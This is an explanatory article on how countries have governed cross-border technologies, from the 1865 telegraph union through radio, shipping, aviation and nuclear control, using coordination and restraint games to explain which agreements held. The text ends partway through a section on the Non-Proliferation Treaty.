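# How the world has governed new technologies across borders, from the telegraph to AI: self-regulation, cooperation between governments, treaties and differing national rules

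## Why technologies that cross borders get common rules, and what forms the rules take

The international governance of technology is the body of rules that more than one country applies to the same technology. Some are treaties between governments, and others are standards, guidelines or promises that companies and scientists wrote for themselves. The practice goes back at least to 1865, when European states agreed on common rules for the telegraph, and has since extended to aircraft, nuclear power, chemical weapons, genetic engineering, the gases that thin the ozone layer, the internet and artificial intelligence (AI). Where no common rule took hold, each country wrote its own, which produced a patchwork of differing rules.

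Governments have several reasons to prefer common rules to differing national ones. The plainest is that some harms cross borders, according to *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, a guide from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly rich countries. For example, national vaccination could not eliminate smallpox while travellers kept bringing it back. The World Health Organization's members agreed on a coordinated programme in the late 1950s, and in 1980 the organisation announced that the disease had been eradicated.

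Differing rules also cost money even when the harm stays within one country, because an exporter has to find out what each country requires, adapt the product, and prove to each authority that it conforms. Regulators can also share work. Countries in the OECD's scheme for chemical testing accept one another's safety data, which the OECD estimates saves more than €309 million a year. But cooperation takes continuing effort, leaves each country with a rule further from what it would have chosen alone, and involves some loss of sovereignty, real or perceived.

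### From promises to supranational bodies

The arrangements differ mainly in who decides and whether the decision binds anyone in law.

| Form | Who decides, and with what force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Scientists or companies write rules for themselves, without legal force | The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) |
| Soft law | Governments or firms endorse principles that do not legally bind them | The OECD's 2019 principles on AI |
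| Government network | Regulators work directly with their counterparts abroad, often informally | The International Competition Network of antitrust authorities |
| Mutual recognition | Each state accepts the other's approvals or audits without making the rules identical | The Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand |
| Treaty | States that ratify the text bind themselves under international law | The 1967 Outer Space Treaty |
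| Framework convention | A treaty sets goals and procedures first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols | The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| Supranational body, strictly | An institution's decisions bind member states without each one's consent | Euratom, the European atomic energy community |

These are points on a continuum, and governments often use several at once. The OECD's *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* counts mutual recognition as one of eleven mechanisms for such co-operation. Networks of regulators are also common, and Abbott, Kauffmann and Lee's *The contribution of trans-governmental networks of regulators to international regulatory co-operation* examines their membership, working methods and powers.

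Rules can have an effect even when they are not legally binding. The OECD backs its recommendations with peer review, and national legislatures can make non-binding rules binding by writing them into domestic law. Similarly, Greenspon (2020), in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, recounts that the rules scientists set at Asilomar became the basis of official US guidelines a year later. Greenspon also says the persistent weakness of rules that companies write for themselves is the companies' conflict of interest.

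The word "supranational" has two meanings. In the strict sense, a supranational body can bind a member that disagrees. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* uses this sense when it observes that no supranational authority exists to enforce treaties. The OECD guide uses the word loosely, for any level above a single regulator's reach. Every row of the table can be supranational in the loose sense, but only the last is in the strict sense. Strictly supranational bodies are rare because states seldom give up the power to refuse a rule.

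### A shared standard and a costly restraint

Whether a weak form of rule is enough depends on the kind of problem the countries have. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes two kinds that are easy to confuse.

Take a communications cable between two countries. Equipment built to standard X does not work with equipment built to standard Y. Country A already makes X and country B already makes Y, so each would prefer its own, but a link that works is worth more to both than one that doesn't. With made-up figures, where higher is better:

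| | B picks X | B picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks X** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | both get 0 |
| **A picks Y** | both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

This is a coordination game. The two may argue for years over whether to use X or Y, but once they have settled on X, B has no reason to leave, because switching to Y alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. Nobody needs to inspect B's equipment or threaten B to keep it on X.

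Restraint poses a different problem. Suppose five countries could each give up something profitable that harms them all, such as a pollutant. A country that refuses keeps a payoff of 5, while each country that gives it up provides 2 to every country, including itself. These payoffs come from a laboratory game modelled on climate policy in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019).

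| Number of other countries that show restraint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **This country restrains itself** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| **This country refuses** | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |

In every column, refusing yields 3 more than showing restraint. If all five show restraint, each gets 10, but any one of them could get 13 by cheating. If all five reason that way, each gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a signed promise does not change any of the payoffs.

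The political scientist Arthur Stein built a theory of international institutions on this contrast. In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), Stein calls the cable kind of problem a "dilemma of common aversions", in which the parties want to avoid the same bad outcome but disagree about which good one to pick. *Coordination* solves it, and a convention is enough, like a traffic light at a crossroads. The restraint kind is a "dilemma of common interests". It calls for *collaboration*, which tends to produce more formal institutions because it needs ways to catch cheats and secure compliance. Collaboration also depends on verification (declarations, inspections and monitoring), while a shared plug or signal code has little need for it.

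Stein doubted that countries could escape the dilemma simply by meeting repeatedly and answering cheating with cheating, because they cannot count on the game going on forever and the stakes are usually so high that they fear exploitation too much to cooperate. The economist Scott Barrett is a little more hopeful about small groups. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett points out that neighbours deal with one another often, which lets reciprocity work. But Barrett considers it a gross error to reason about some 190 countries as if they were two. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) had already found in two different models that treaties do little for a resource that many countries share.

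In the five-country example, suppose that treaty members decide jointly and restrain themselves only when doing so benefits them as a group. Two members would not restrain themselves, because each would get 4 if they did and 5 if they didn't. Three members would, because each would get 6. If one of the three left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and the country that left would get 5 instead of 6, so it stays. A fourth member would get 8 inside the treaty but 11 outside it, because the other three would continue to restrain themselves. The treaty therefore stops growing at three members, and Barrett and Dannenberg note that it would do so however many countries there were.

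Barrett calls agreements that survive on such terms "self-enforcing", a word Stein uses more narrowly. For Stein, an arrangement is self-enforcing only if a party that deserts it loses immediately and through its own act, as with the cable. Barrett's treaties also have no outside enforcer, but their members may sustain them by punishing one another for deserting.

### How a penalty changes the game

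A fine of 4 on every country that refuses restraint would remove the dilemma. A country that cheated alone would get 9 instead of 13, which is less than the 10 it would get by showing restraint. Even if every other country refused, it would do better to show restraint (2) than to refuse (1). A court could levy such a fine within a country, but Barrett stresses that no third party can effectively do so between countries.

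What the members of a treaty can do is keep something back from outsiders. Clean air is no use for this, because nobody can withhold it from one country alone. Trade is, because it runs between pairs of countries. So Barrett and Dannenberg link the two. Let free trade with each partner be worth 1. Countries that show restraint trade freely with one another and put tariffs on everyone else; the outsiders trade freely among themselves and retaliate. The payoffs become:

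| Number of other countries that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **This country joins and restrains itself** | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| **This country stays out** | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

In the last column, where all four others have joined, a country gets 14 by joining and 13 by staying out, so no member gains by leaving, as with the cable. But if nobody has joined, each country gets 9, and a country that joins alone gets 2, so none gains by going first. Reserving a benefit for members has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which a country gains by joining only if all four others do. If trade is worth 3 per partner instead of 1, three others are enough.

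The experiment confirmed that getting over the tipping point is the hard part. Barrett and Dannenberg had German undergraduates play in groups of five for small sums. When a single player could push the whole group into the linked game, all 20 groups with the weaker trade benefit tried it, and fewer than half coordinated successfully. Under a treaty-like rule, the linked game began only if four of the five voted for it, and those four then had to show restraint. Three-quarters of the groups tried it, and they succeeded. Students who can read their payoffs off a sheet have an easier task than governments, so the result is better evidence that the rule helps than of how often real treaties would succeed. Real treaties do use the rule, by requiring a minimum number of ratifications before anyone is bound, so a country loses nothing by signing early.

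Barrett and Dannenberg interpret two real agreements this way. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer banned trade in the controlled gases with countries that hadn't joined. MARPOL, an agreement on oil pollution at sea, set a technical standard for tankers, and coastal states had good reason to bar tankers that didn't meet it from their ports.

A penalty works only if others believe the members will carry it out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives an example. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared counter-tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, to start in December 2003, less than a year before a US presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the deadline, and the EU never had to impose its own.

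Barrett draws a three-part test from such cases. A treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require them to change their behavior substantially. Meeting any two of these conditions is easy. For example, nearly every state has joined the UN's framework convention on climate change and compliance is perfect, but the convention does not require anyone to cut emissions. High compliance alone is therefore poor evidence that a treaty works. In slides for a talk, Barrett (2016) advised negotiators to aim for coordination, because the international system is very good at it and very bad at enforcement.

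### Arbitrage and the two races

If countries keep their own rules, companies can move an activity to the place with the lightest ones, which is called regulatory arbitrage. This raises the fear of a race to the bottom, in which governments relax their standards one after another to keep or attract business. Such a race has the structure of the restraint game, because each government gains by undercutting the rest, but all end up with weaker rules than they wanted.

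The evidence for such races is weaker than the fear of them suggests. *Exporting Standards*, by the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2014), reports that firms have not moved to "pollution havens" in large numbers, though there are some examples. Often the race has been toward stricter rules instead, which the political scientist David Vogel called the "California effect". California is a large market with strict consumer and environmental rules. A manufacturer that wants to sell there has to meet them, and may find it cheaper to build everything to the Californian standard than to run two production lines.

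Bradford (2012) extended the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect*, which first set out the term. One jurisdiction's rule spreads in this way only if several conditions hold together. The jurisdiction must have a large market, the will to adopt strict rules, and regulators able to enforce them. The rule must apply to something that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, the firm's product or conduct must be hard to vary by market, because a company that can cheaply make a separate version for Europe has no reason to follow the European rule anywhere else.

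Where these conditions hold, firms follow the strict rule worldwide even though no other country has adopted it, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. Exporters that have already paid to comply may then lobby at home for the same law, so that their domestic rivals face the same costs. If they succeed, the effect becomes de jure. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, argued that when great powers disagree, the world gets rival standards. Bradford replies that the stricter regulator wins when the conditions above hold. Both claims can be true of different goods, because Bradford's argument does not predict a common rule for an activity that can easily move or that firms can easily divide.

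### Acting too early or too late

Timing is a difficulty for every form in the table. David Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980) described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, governments cannot tell what harm it will do, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the harm is plain, industries, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this, and looked instead for ways to keep technologies correctable.

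Borders make it harder to decide when to regulate a new technology, because a country that acts early may only drive the work elsewhere. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on AI governance, gives one example of regulating too early and one of regulating too late: the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and governments let social media run for two decades before they tried to deal with its harms.

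*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that industrial democracies have managed many risks well, so the dilemma cannot be taken literally to mean that control is impossible. Some new technologies did harm in familiar ways. A novel engine, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists understand. In other cases, such as civil aviation and nuclear power, a small number of competent operators could build precaution into equipment and routine. Risks that arise from research, before anyone deploys a product, have also proved manageable. Control has worked less well where people first had to discover how a technology does harm, where the harm depends on how people and politics respond, and where the technology is a broad, loosely defined capability with no single use to regulate.

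## Telegraphs, ships and aircraft, 1865 to 1944

European governments made their first lasting common rules for a new technology in order to connect their telegraph networks. Rules for radio, ships and aircraft followed over the next eighty years. A common explanation for their success is that they solved coordination problems, in which nobody gains by leaving a shared standard. This explanation fits the telegraph well but shipping much less well, because a safe ship costs more to run than an unsafe one.

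### The telegraph union

In 1850 a telegram from France to the German state of Baden stopped at Strasbourg. A French operator wrote it out and handed it to a colleague from Baden, who translated it and sent it on to Kehl, where Baden's network began. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the telegraph union's successor, describes the procedure in *Paris, 1865* (2015). High prices were another obstacle. Carsten Tank Nielsen, who ran Norway's telegraphs, later recalled that each administration kept domestic rates low and balanced its budget by charging as much as it could for foreign and transit traffic.

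Governments first coordinated cross-border telegraphy in small groups. Prussia and Austria linked Berlin and Vienna under a treaty of 1849. Since the line could not carry messages both ways at once, Austrian telegrams went first on even days and Prussian ones on odd days. In 1850 Prussia, Austria, Bavaria and Saxony founded a telegraph union. A year later it decided to connect its members' lines physically and adopted Morse's apparatus for all of them, which removed the need for border clerks. France and four neighbours formed a western union in 1855 with nearly the same rules. By 1865 the main job was to merge two working systems. Twenty states signed a convention in Paris that May, and only 11 of its 63 articles were new.

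The convention provided for standard equipment, uniform operating instructions and common accounts in French francs. Each state would charge a single rate across its territory instead of by zone, except in the distant eastern lands of Russia and Turkey. Most members also let private senders use cipher, according to the proceedings in *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965). France had not invited Britain, whose telegraphs belonged to private companies.

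To keep the rules up to date, the members cut the convention from 65 articles to 21 at St Petersburg in 1875. They kept only general policy in the convention and moved everything likely to change into separate regulations. Technical experts could revise these and the rates at "administrative conferences" without reopening the treaty. The ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (St. Petersburg, 1875)* records that diplomats did not revise the convention itself again until 1932. The union had a small bureau in Bern from 1868 but no inspectors. It hardly needed them, because an administration that ignored the operating rules would mainly have disrupted its own customers' telegrams.

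### Marconi and the radio conferences

In radio's early years, Guglielmo Marconi's company had its operators refuse, except in emergencies, to exchange messages with stations that used rival equipment. Unlike the two countries in the cable example, the company stood to gain from incompatibility, because a shipowner who bought a rival's set could contact Marconi's stations only in emergencies.

Germany called nine countries to Berlin in 1903 to stop this. Its chief delegate argued that a monopoly would hold back a young technology, as the historian George Codding recounts in an extract held by the ITU. Germany also had a military motive, since Britain already dominated the world's undersea cables and might come to dominate radio. Britain and Italy led the opposition, but the conference drafted rules that coast stations must serve ships whatever system they used and that calls for help must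 have priority.

A larger conference turned the draft into a treaty in 1906. Tower (1906), the American ambassador in Berlin, described the bargaining in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*. Britain and Italy had contracts with Marconi that forbade them to exchange messages with other systems. Opponents of a rule requiring such exchanges said that different systems could not communicate effectively. The US delegates answered that, after three years of experiments, their navy was using eight different systems. The conference adopted the rule for traffic between ship and shore, but let a government exempt some coast stations if it provided others that would serve everyone. The British delegation had promised to fight a similar rule for traffic between ships "tooth and nail". The conference put that rule in an additional agreement, which Britain and Italy were free not to sign.

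The treaty also gave other countries a reason to join. Under Article 14, a member's coast station could refuse to transmit to a ship from a non-member country. This is an early example of the incentive that Barrett and Dannenberg studied, a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders.

The next conference opened in London in June 1912, less than two months after the *Titanic* sank. Governments had planned it before the disaster. By the time they met, resistance to compulsory communication between rival radio systems had gone, and Marconi's company announced that it had given up its policy of refusing it. The new treaty, reproduced in HMSO's *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913), obliged every ship station to exchange messages with every other. It exempted new inventions that by their nature could not communicate with older systems, but not "devices adopted solely with the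 object of preventing intercommunication".

### Safety at sea after the Titanic

Radio compatibility would not have saved most of the *Titanic*'s passengers, because the ship had lifeboat places for about half the people on board and the only radio operator on the nearby *Californian* had gone to bed. Under the 1906 rules, coast stations generally had to operate around the clock but ships did not, as Hersey (2012) of the US Coast Guard notes. The London conference required continuous duty on first-class ships. On second-class ships where a permanent watch was impracticable, operators had to listen for the first ten minutes of every hour, according to a July 1912 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

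Thirteen countries then negotiated the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which they signed in London in January 1914. It required lifeboat places and lifejackets for everyone on board, regular drills, inspections during and after construction, and a patrol to warn of icebergs. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* reports that only five of the thirteen ratified it, and that Britain reserved the right to delay enforcement until the war was over. UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* gives 1 July 1915 as the date it took effect, but *History of life-saving appliances requirements*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, says the war prevented it from taking effect. Either way, the 1914 text did little by itself, but governments carried parts of it into a new convention in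 1929.

Later versions followed in 1948, 1960 and 1974. The 1974 version made the convention easier to amend through a new procedure that the IMO calls tacit acceptance. An amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object beforehand. The convention now has 168 members, which together account for 99% of the world's shipping.

However, joining does not make a ship safe. Lifeboats, crew training and repairs cost money, and an owner who saves on them can undercut competitors who pay for them. This makes ship safety much more like the restraint game than like the cable.

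### Flags of convenience and port inspection

A merchant ship's flag shows its nationality, and international law leaves enforcement mainly to that country, so owners can choose who enforces the rules by choosing where to register. In the 1920s, American owners moved passenger ships to Panama's flag to escape Prohibition, according to *History and role of the Flag State* by Seafarers' Rights International. Liberia opened its register to foreign owners in 1948, under the direction of a company founded by a former US secretary of state. Such countries attracted owners by letting them hire crews anywhere in the world and by charging registration fees but little or no income tax, according to the historian Rodney Carlisle's *Second Registers* (2009). Many had no inspectors of their own and did not hire any.

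This is regulatory arbitrage on a very large scale. Greece, China and Japan were the biggest shipowning countries at the start of 2026, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the biggest registers, which together held about 45% of the world's carrying capacity, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Only 562 of the 5,124 Greek-owned ships flew the Greek flag in January 2025, the newspaper To Vima reports.

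Taxes and wages explain much of the movement, but lax rules seem to have mattered too. Carlisle cites a comparison from the 1990s in which the Isle of Man was the cheapest register for large tankers but insisted on well-maintained ships. Panama and Liberia charged much more and still had far more tonnage, which Carlisle attributes to their lighter regulation. Established business ties could account for some of the difference.

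Governments with busy ports eventually agreed to check visiting ships. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. The German flag authority, in Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, attributes the accident to a steering failure, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and weak safety management. Western European authorities had just agreed to check living and working conditions on visiting ships. Public anger over the spill led them to a wider agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), which took effect in July 1982. It has 27 member authorities, including Canada's, while Russia's membership is suspended.

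The method relies on the fact that a ship in port is under the port state's jurisdiction, whatever its flag. An inspector boards, checks the certificates and looks over the ship. If something seems wrong, a more detailed inspection follows, and the inspector can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. Each day of delay costs the owner money. The Paris MoU also publishes every flag's record, so that cargo owners can avoid the bad ones, and inspectors take the flag's rating into account when they assess a ship's risk. These figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the Paris MoU's *White List* (2026) and its *Black List* (2026):

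| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Share detained | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The ratings allow for chance. The benchmark is a detention rate of 7%, which would mean about ten detentions in Cameroon's 138 inspections. The threshold for the black list is 15, so a few extra detentions by chance are not enough to blacklist a flag.

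The Bahamas and Malta show that an open register need not be a bad one. Published records gave such countries a commercial reason to turn away substandard ships, but not all of those ships disappeared. Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, describes a growing "shadow fleet" that has left mainstream registers for small and often fake ones.

It is harder to tell how much safer inspection has made the sea. The detention rate in the Paris region was 4.25% in 2022, 3.81% in 2023 and 4.03% in 2024, according to IIMS's *Paris MoU releases 2024 Annual Report*. A flat rate could mean that ships are no better, or that inspectors have become better at choosing which ones to board. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* repeats a claim by the Tokyo MoU, the equivalent agreement for Asia and the Pacific, that it has eliminated substandard shipping. The claim rests on casualties and detentions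 having fallen together, but newer ships and better navigation could have reduced both.

### How the Maritime Labour Convention reaches non-members

A port state can also apply a treaty to ships whose governments never joined it. Clause 2.4 of the Paris memorandum (reproduced in the University of Oregon's treaty database) requires authorities to give such ships "no more favourable treatment" than ships whose governments have joined.

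Article V of the Maritime Labour Convention, which the International Labour Organization adopted in 2006, contains the same principle. The convention sets minimum standards for seafarers' pay, rest, food, medical care and passage home. Larger ships from member countries carry a certificate that they meet these standards, and a port inspector normally accepts it unless there are signs of a problem. A ship from a non-member has no certificate under the convention, so the inspector may examine conditions on board in detail. If conditions are clearly hazardous, or the breaches are serious or repeated, the inspector can hold the ship in port.

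The convention does not bind the non-member's government, but it applies to the ship because the ship has entered a member's territory. An owner therefore gains little by choosing a flag outside the convention, unless the ship trades only between ports that do not check. Breaches still occur, and seafarers' employment agreements accounted for 1.3% of all deficiencies that inspectors recorded in 2025 (Paris MoU, 2026).

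### Aircraft: from Paris and Havana to Chicago

Governments wrote the first general treaty on aviation at the Paris peace conference in 1919. It recognised each state's sovereignty over its airspace and created a commission that could change most of the technical rules by a three-quarters vote. Changes bound every member, even those that voted against them. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. In 1928 it joined other American states in signing a rival convention in Havana, which had no technical annexes and no permanent body to write any. Aviation had two overlapping systems until 1944, when 52 states signed the Chicago Convention, which replaced both.

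Chicago created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. It makes a new standard in several steps:

1. A government, an international body or ICAO's staff puts a proposal to the Air Navigation Commission, whose 19 members serve as independent experts although states nominate them.
2. A panel of specialists drafts the text. Some come from outside government; the air traffic controllers' federation nominates several, as IFATCA's *Making SARPs* explains.
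3. The commission sends the draft to all member states for comment and revises it.
4. ICAO's Council, on which 36 states sit, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. Reaching this point typically takes about two years, ICAO says.
5. The standard takes effect unless a majority of all members register their disapproval. The Council also sets a later date from which states should apply it.

A state that cannot or will not comply with a standard may lawfully depart from it, but Article 38 requires the state to notify ICAO immediately of any difference between its own practice and the standard. ICAO then informs the other members. For example, a mountainous country with no room for the wide safety strip that a standard requires beside each runway could file a difference, and foreign airlines would learn of it. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*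 notes that this duty does not cover differences from recommended practices.

This is weaker than the Paris commission's power, but opting out has limits. Article 33 obliges states to recognise one another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if the issuing country's requirements at least match ICAO's minimum standards. Over the high seas, states cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air.

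Article 38 works only if governments report honestly, and for decades nobody checked systematically. ICAO began compulsory audits in 1999. Its auditors examine the national regulator rather than individual airlines. They look at the country's aviation law, how it trains and pays for inspectors and issues licences, and whether it follows up the problems it finds. ICAO then publishes a score, and the government has to submit a plan to correct the failings, but ICAO cannot fine anyone or close an airport.

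The United States had already added a penalty of its own, which was to limit access to a market that other countries needed. Since 1992 its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States meet ICAO's standards. It puts those that do in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. When the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but not add new ones, and US airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own flight codes. Mexico amended its aviation law and regained Category 1 in September 2023.

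### How much coordination explains

The Chicago conference allows a fairly clean comparison because the same governments negotiated two subjects in the same weeks. They agreed on a system for technical standards but not on who could fly which routes. The United States wanted open competition on routes, while Britain wanted an international authority to share out the traffic. One side's gain on routes was largely the other's loss, and governments left them to bargaining between pairs of countries. Similarly, the 1906 radio treaty had left naval and military stations almost entirely free of its rules.

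Coordination explains much about which rules governments managed to agree on, but the record of agreement looks better than it was because negotiators often left the hardest disputes out of the treaty. Coordination does not explain compliance with rules that cost money. That depended on someone who could refuse entry, such as a port inspector or the FAA, and on ships and aircraft having to arrive somewhere to earn money.

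## Nuclear technology and rival powers since 1945

A country can run a bomb programme entirely within its own borders, so outsiders can check on it only by inspecting its sites, watching from a distance or owning the plants. The United States proposed international ownership in 1946, but the plan failed within months. Governments later built a weaker system of inspections, which now covers nearly every country without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union also made narrow deals, mostly on matters where each could check the other's compliance for itself.

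Nuclear technology is dual-use in an unusually direct way. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to under 5% for most power stations and to about 90% for weapons. Reactors turn some of the other uranium in their fuel into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the used fuel. A country with a complete civilian fuel industry therefore already has most of what it needs to make a bomb.

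### The 1946 plan for international ownership

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study international control. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished a plan in March. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own or lease all the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits. It would also run all the "dangerous" plants, meaning those with military uses, and do its own research on bombs. Countries could run power stations and laboratories under licence from the agency.

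Oppenheimer's group had concluded that inspection alone would not work, because if governments could lawfully own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to judge what each government meant to do with them. If only the Authority could own such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The group also wanted the Authority to spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would have a large head start.

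The plan would have let countries run reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the planners believed could not be used in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that no such fuel exists, so the line between safe and dangerous activities was less clear than the planners thought.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's proposal and changed it before presenting it. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan.

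| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control of the industry** | The Authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants; private firms do the mining and refining | Governments keep their industries and promise not to make or use atomic weapons |
| **When the US gives up its bombs** | At the end of several stages, with no date | Once controls and penalties are in operation | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
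| **Response to a breach** | Early warning, so that others can react | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes offenders under its own law; the veto remains |

The first plan would have relied on transparency and cooperation for enforcement instead of immediate penalties, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode. Baruch thought this inadequate. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could make a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The UN Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block a penalty, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto in atomic matters. This would have made the Authority's regime supranational in the strict sense, since even a great power could not have blocked a penalty against itself.

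Baruch's other important change was to the order of the steps. His plan called for an early survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, but the United States would stop making bombs only after the whole system was working. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium reserves, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. Gromyko's plan had the same fault in reverse, because it required the United States to destroy its arsenal before anyone had shown that controls on other countries worked.

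### Rival explanations of the failure

In December 1946 ten of the UN atomic commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Historians have blamed the plan's failure on its terms, the negotiators and Stalin.

The negotiators made things worse. Baruch spent months insisting that no country should be able to veto punishment for breaking the treaty. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all considered this beside the point, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it outside the UN, even by going to war, and no UN vote would prevent them. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, and he could no longer give way on it.

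But a better negotiator would probably have failed too. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that a deal was possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, each leader's refusal was partly a response to the other's, as in the restraint game, and Stalin was not solely to blame.

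American support for international control was widespread but weak. The army was shrinking, and many officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. They also expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

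Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several factors would each have been enough to cause the failure. The most general factor is a trade-off between transparency and security, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have analysed. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown its bombers where the Soviet plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal would have required very different circumstances, such as rough equality of arms or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. They warn that this is only one case and that the records are much thinner on the Soviet side. They wrote with AI in mind, but how well the nuclear analogy fits AI is a separate question.

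### Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and Euratom

By 1953 both superpowers had the bomb, so it was too late to propose keeping it from them. In December President Eisenhower offered the UN a more limited plan, "Atoms for Peace". The nuclear powers would each give some of their fissile material to an international agency, which would distribute it for power, medicine and farming. The plan led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957. The pool of material stayed small because countries preferred to buy from one another directly. The agency's lasting task was to check that nuclear aid stayed in peaceful use. At first it checked only particular reactors and shipments, and only where the supplier and the buyer had agreed.

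Atoms for Peace reversed Oppenheimer's reasoning. The Authority would have kept dangerous technology away from national governments, while the new agency helped countries acquire the technology and then inspected how they used it.

Western Europe adopted something closer to the 1946 design. France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries signed a treaty in 1957 to found Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Euratom legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian industries, but the companies that hold the material may use it freely. Its inspectors answer to the European Commission and may enter any civilian plant. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can take away its material or put the plant under outside management for up to four months, though the company's government must agree to the choice of manager. In 1990 the Commission put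 a German fuel maker under outside management.

Euratom shows that strictly supranational control of a dangerous industry can work. It is weak evidence that rival powers could have had such control, because its members were friendly governments and the treaty exempts material intended for defence. France was a member in good standing when it tested its first bomb in 1960.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

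The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, divides its members into two classes. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. In return, members without weapons have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 states belong, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

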